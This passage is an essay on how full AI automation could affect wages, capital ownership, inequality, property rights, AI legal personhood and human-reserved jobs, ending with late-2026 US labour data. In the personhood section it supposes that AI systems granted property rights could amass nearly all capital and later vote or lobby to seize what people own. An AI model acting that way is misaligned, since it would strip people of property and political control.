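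The two models disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages under full automation with wages in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after a collapse equals what workers would earn if machines had never taken over any tasks. Workers could therefore earn at least as much as they would without machines and still be much poorer than people are now, because today's wages depend heavily on working with machines.

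### Who would own the machines

People who own enough of the machines don't need wages. Shares worth $50,000 yield $2,500 a year at a 5% return and $10,000 at 20%, so even modest savings might support someone in a fast-growing economy, but people who own nothing would get no investment income.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments redistributed wealth. They take the idea from the economist Thomas Piketty, who thought the rich pull ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer became less useful and the workers needed to use them became more valuable, so wages rose. Robots that work without people would remove this correction.

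Income and wealth are already very unequal in the United States. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022, 42% owned no shares. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes, which contribute nothing to building robots.

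High returns would widen these gaps quickly. If two families start equally rich, but one reinvests all its income and the other spends half, a 5% return makes the first about three times as rich as the second after 50 years. A 20% return makes it almost 80 times as rich.

Poor countries might do even worse. They have caught up partly by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive, and that approach wouldn't help once machines could replace those workers.

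Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They think such taxes would be easier to justify than taxes on work, because governments would no longer need to reward effort. But they would be harder to collect, because investors could move new investment to countries with lower taxes. Suppose one country raised its tax and all new investment went to a low-tax rival that had started with the same amount of capital. The rival would have twice as much capital as the first country after around a decade if the annual return were 5%, but within a year if it were 100%. The tax would therefore need international agreement, and a country that refused to join might soon outgrow all the others.

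Supporting everyone would take much less than equalising wealth. If output per person grew tenfold, a tenth of it could give every person today's average income. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a world in which he is a thousand times richer and somebody else owns a galaxy, provided the political system is stable. He worries more about great wealth turning into political power.

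### Whether property would outlast the owners' usefulness

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Trammell and Patel assume human property rights will survive. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on those rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says property has not historically survived changes of this size.

The law already protects many owners whose work nobody needs, such as heirs who have never had a job. But the judges and police who enforce it are people with their own property and pensions to protect. If machines did that work, protection would depend on the machines' goals or on whoever controlled them. The monasteries of Tudor England owned a great deal of land but had few means of defending it, and Henry VIII took it within a few years.

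*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that those in power would have less reason to care about people whose labour they didn't need. Votes are therefore only partial protection, because a majority that passed a tax on the owners of AI would still depend on those in power to collect it.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that a society could deliberately keep some of that power widely spread. They compare this to people going to the gym once their jobs no longer kept them fit. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit's reply that people's share of useful force would fall to zero along with their share of production. That seems right if machines run the armies and can't be turned against their controllers. It would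 also be very dangerous to give many people the means to do serious damage.

### Legal personhood for machines

One way to keep property in human hands would be to forbid machines from owning any. Mowshowitz mentions a proposal by Guive Assadi to instead give AI systems property rights, so that they have a stake in the legal system. A machine with savings to lose might have a reason to obey the law, and it could make contracts and pay compensation.

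Mowshowitz thinks the machines would then end up with nearly all the capital, because they would be the best investors. They could get there without breaking any law, much as the automated charity Alexander imagined could outgrow its human neighbours. They might later vote or lobby to take what people had left. Giving them voting rights would be especially dangerous, since a system that could copy itself a billion times could win any election.

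Pope Leo XIV (2026) argued against AI personhood in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address at the Vatican on 30 October. He said machines are tools that don't experience joy or pain, and that granting them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity. Suppose a delivery company registers each of its AI drivers as a legal person with $1,000 in the bank. If one of them causes $1 million in harm, the victim may collect only the $1,000.

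Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance or by holding the company liable as well, so the objection doesn't rule out every form of personhood. It also doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. If some turned out to suffer, a law could forbid cruelty to them without letting them own land, as animal cruelty laws already do for animals.

Even under a ban on machine ownership, machines could direct most of the economy while people owned every share. Companies are already legal persons, and a human shareholder can approve whatever an AI manager recommends. The ban would still be useful, because it would leave someone with the legal right to dismiss the manager.

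### Work that people want a human to do

Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply where customers want the worker to be human, since no amount of computing power can supply that. He doubts that many customers would insist on a human, and asks whether parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". Few would refuse, but parents might still want a person to sit with the child overnight.

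Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do every job. Such work could pay well even if it were a small part of the economy. If output grew twentyfold and people spent 5% of it on human services, total wages would equal today's entire output.

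A musician, a nurse and a priest can pay one another for their services, but they also need food and electricity. If machines produce those, the three can earn the money to buy them only if people who own machines or receive public money spend some of their income on human services.

The kinds of human work also differ in how many people they could support.

- **Sport and art.** Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still follow human champions. But millions can watch the same match, so a few stars earn most of the money.
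- **Care and companionship.** A carer can look after only a few people at a time, so this work could employ far more people. It is also where a patient, tireless machine might change what people prefer.
- **Public office.** A law can reserve these posts for people, which would preserve some of their power as well as their pay. The power is real only if they have time to use it. A judge who signs 1,000 AI-written rulings in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each.

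In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery sees great potential in making content, but concedes that this might be wishful thinking. Preferences may change when children grow up with machines that entertain and comfort them. But people who value human company might pay more for it as everything else gets cheaper. Nobody has good evidence yet about which effect would be stronger.

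### The labour market in late 2026

American employment figures show no general collapse in demand for people. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs had fallen slightly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above their earlier trend.

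Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the counts leave out people who would have been hired if not for AI. Goldman Sachs does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

Even perfect figures would be a weak test of the long-run claim, because today's AI still needs people for much of the work around it. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise at first, as they do under business as usual. The construction jobs are also consistent with both scenarios, because builders are in demand until robots can build data centres. Few economists think AI has already made most workers redundant, and low unemployment in 2026 is evidence against that view.

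Better tests would look at each form of protection separately.

| Protection | Evidence that it is holding | Evidence that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Pay keeps rising in jobs where AI can do nearly every task | Pay in those jobs falls along with the price of computing power |
| Ownership | Ordinary households own a growing share of AI companies | The fastest-growing companies stay private and their owners reinvest nearly everything |
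| Law and politics | Governments collect taxes that AI companies oppose | Companies avoid the taxes by moving, or officials can't overrule the systems they use |
| Demand for people | Customers pay extra for human care when a machine is as good and much cheaper | Only a few stars can still charge more for being human |

Another useful measure would be how much human labour goes into making a robot or a data centre, including the labour in its materials and parts. If that amount approached zero, machines would be close to reproducing without people, and adding more machines would no longer raise demand for workers. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating.

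Low unemployment is a poor reason to put off decisions about ownership. Most people can buy shares only out of their wages, so becoming owners would be much harder for them after wages had collapsed.
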